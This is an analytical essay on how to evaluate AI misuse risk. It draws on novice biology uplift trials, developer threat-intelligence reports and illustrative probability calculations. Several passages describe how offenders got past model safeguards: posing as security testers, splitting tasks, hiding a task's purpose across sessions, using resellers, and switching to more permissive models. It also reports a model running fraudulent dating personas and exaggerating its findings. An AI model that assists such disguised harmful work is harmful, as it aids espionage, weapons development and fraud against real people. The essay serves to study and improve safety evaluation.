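Novices fail to use some of a model's ability even before any lab work begins. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with or without access to several models. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 percent, novices using models scored 25 percent, and experts without models scored 33 percent.

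Novices get less help from models in the laboratory because they often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

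Real help with one task can also be hard to see in the success rate for a whole chain of tasks. Suppose people complete both of the other core tasks 10 percent of the time, regardless of whether they succeed at growing cells. Raising success at growing cells from 55 to 69 percent would raise success at the whole chain only from 5.5 to 6.9 percent, or about one extra person in a group of 77. A model could score very well on questions about every task and still make no visible difference to the final outcome if it can't help with the hardest one.

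These losses mean that a test of a model's knowledge overestimates what a novice will do with the model, at least within eight weeks. They are weaker evidence about determined offenders, who can take longer, learn to use the models better and recruit people with experience. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

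Evaluators also can't use the trial to compare one model's test results with its effect on people, because every participant in the model group could use all the models. They would need a trial in which different groups used models with different scores under internal attack. The co-author says adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but took a team of four more than a year.

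### A result dated by its models

When the trial began, the best available models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. METR counts four frontier model launches during the trial and proposes running two large trials a year to keep results current. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

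Developers have since become less confident that their models are harmless in this field. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models clearly could not give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can't offer the same assurance about its current ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that models can increasingly do parts of biological design themselves. That removes some of the steps at which a novice would go wrong, but not the lab work.

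The UK AI Security Institute has reported larger effects than Hong and colleagues did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with a model are almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. It also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and the laboratory finding does not show how many novices would have succeeded without a model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells.

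After learning the trial's result, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Parry and colleagues note that models have recently exceeded most forecasters' expectations on benchmarks. Nobody has published a repeat with late-2026 models, so the low figure from 2025 is a poor reason to dismiss a worrying internal test today.

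### How offenders obtained help

Hackers have given the clearest demonstration of what skilled people can do with a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

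The hackers posed as employees of security firms who were testing defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. They used no exotic attack on the model, and most of their hacking tools were standard and freely available. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

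Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, repeatedly describes users hiding the purpose of a task. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back within hours to ask Claude why. Other offenders operated under someone else's name by using stolen account keys or unauthorised resellers.

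In some cases of real misuse, the model hardly refused at all. A company in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude replied in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. Each message looked harmless, and the fraud lay in the dating-app users' belief that the personas were real. Measuring how often an attack overcomes refusals would therefore miss this kind of misuse.

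Help from a model also doesn't guarantee that an operation works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some social media posts from a single AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. For two scams run from Cambodia, the company had little evidence beyond what the scammers typed, and it could not verify how much money they made.

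There is little public evidence on the use of open models with their refusals removed, although removing them takes few resources. OpenAI found that an influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement ran AI models on its own computers. Anthropic found that a developer of software for electronic warfare ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Neither company reported that the users had removed the refusals. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model on a private machine.

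### The cases that developers miss

Misuse reports cover only the offenders that developers caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of these accounts were used to build offensive tools such as malware. The share among all malicious users could be higher or lower.

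Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 careless offenders and 200 careful ones misuse a model, and the developer catches and bans half of the careless ones (500) and 5 percent of the careful ones (10). Careful offenders then make up about 2 percent of known offenders but 17 percent of all offenders. If the developer improves its detection the next year, the number of known cases could rise even if misuse has fallen.

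This bias is a particular problem for anyone checking a stress test, because the unforeseen prompts that the test is meant to cover may slip past the safeguards unnoticed, in which case they won't appear in the reports either. Published case studies are also biased in the other direction. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel cases for its reports and says they are not typical misuse.

Like other public records of AI incidents, the reports also lack the totals needed to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic says how many organisations the espionage group targeted, but not how many harmful requests the group made or how many Claude refused. Even so, the reports give evaluators good reason to add disguised or divided requests to tests that lack them.

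### Safeguards outside the model

An internal test covers only the model, but people use a closed model through a service that may also include classifiers, identity checks, country restrictions, and investigators who ban accounts. An internal test bypasses these safeguards and can therefore over-predict misuse.

Suppose an internal attack shows that a model can be made to give harmful help with 90 percent of requests, and that prompts can achieve the same. If a classifier independently stops 95 percent of the harmful answers, an attempt succeeds only 4.5 percent of the time. An offender who can make 50 independent attempts still has a 90 percent chance of at least one success:

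1 − (1 − 0.045)^50 ≈ 0.90

If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 21 percent. So the size of the over-prediction depends as much on how quickly the developer notices the attempts as on how well the classifier works.

In one of Anthropic's cases from 2026, a researcher in a country where the company offers no service spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't allege that the researcher meant any harm. The company's biological classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest available. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. A test of the strongest Claude model with its safeguards removed would have greatly overestimated the help this person received.

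Outside safeguards have gaps too. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a reseller platform that served virologists in unsupported countries, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic's classifiers also mostly let through two projects on novel toxins, because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and many of the test questions may never have triggered a safeguard, so it isn't a bypass rate. Still, it suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume safeguards greatly reduce risk without measuring the reduction.

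### Combinations of models, tools and people

A test of one model can underestimate misuse when offenders have other resources. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the offenders OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several models and tend to fit AI into their existing methods. The dating-app company, for instance, used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for human workers, and a third for pictures. The human workers took the video calls, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real.

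Even a perfect internal attack on each model separately can miss what a combination can do. Imagine a harmful project with three steps, all of which must succeed, and two models with their refusals removed:

| | Planning | Programming | Specialist step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 90% | 14% |
| Better model for each step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

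If the steps succeed independently, an offender with only one of the models succeeds at most 16 percent of the time, less than a quarter of the rate with both. Someone who already knows how to do the specialist step could replace model B. The Yemeni group was close to this case, since it had its own hardware and engineering experience and used Claude in place of programmers.

Offenders can also get around one model's refusal by using another model. After Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests from the reseller platform, the platform's developer rerouted such requests to more permissive models from other companies. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese influence operation plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but OpenAI later saw status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* found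 in January 2026 that an open model combined with a well-protected closed one can give more dangerous help than the open model could alone.

More resources don't always help, because people may combine them badly. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several models at once, and about half the participants were unsure what to make of the different answers. On most of the tests for which the researchers had figures, the best single model beat the novices who could consult it. The clearest exception was a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 28 percent on it, and the best model alone scored 21 percent. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have inflated their scores.

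Experienced teams would probably combine models, tools and their own knowledge better than novices do, so a trial with experts would be a better guide to the most serious misuse. In its account of the novice trial, METR calls for such studies to begin now but expects them to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision because it could be dangerous.
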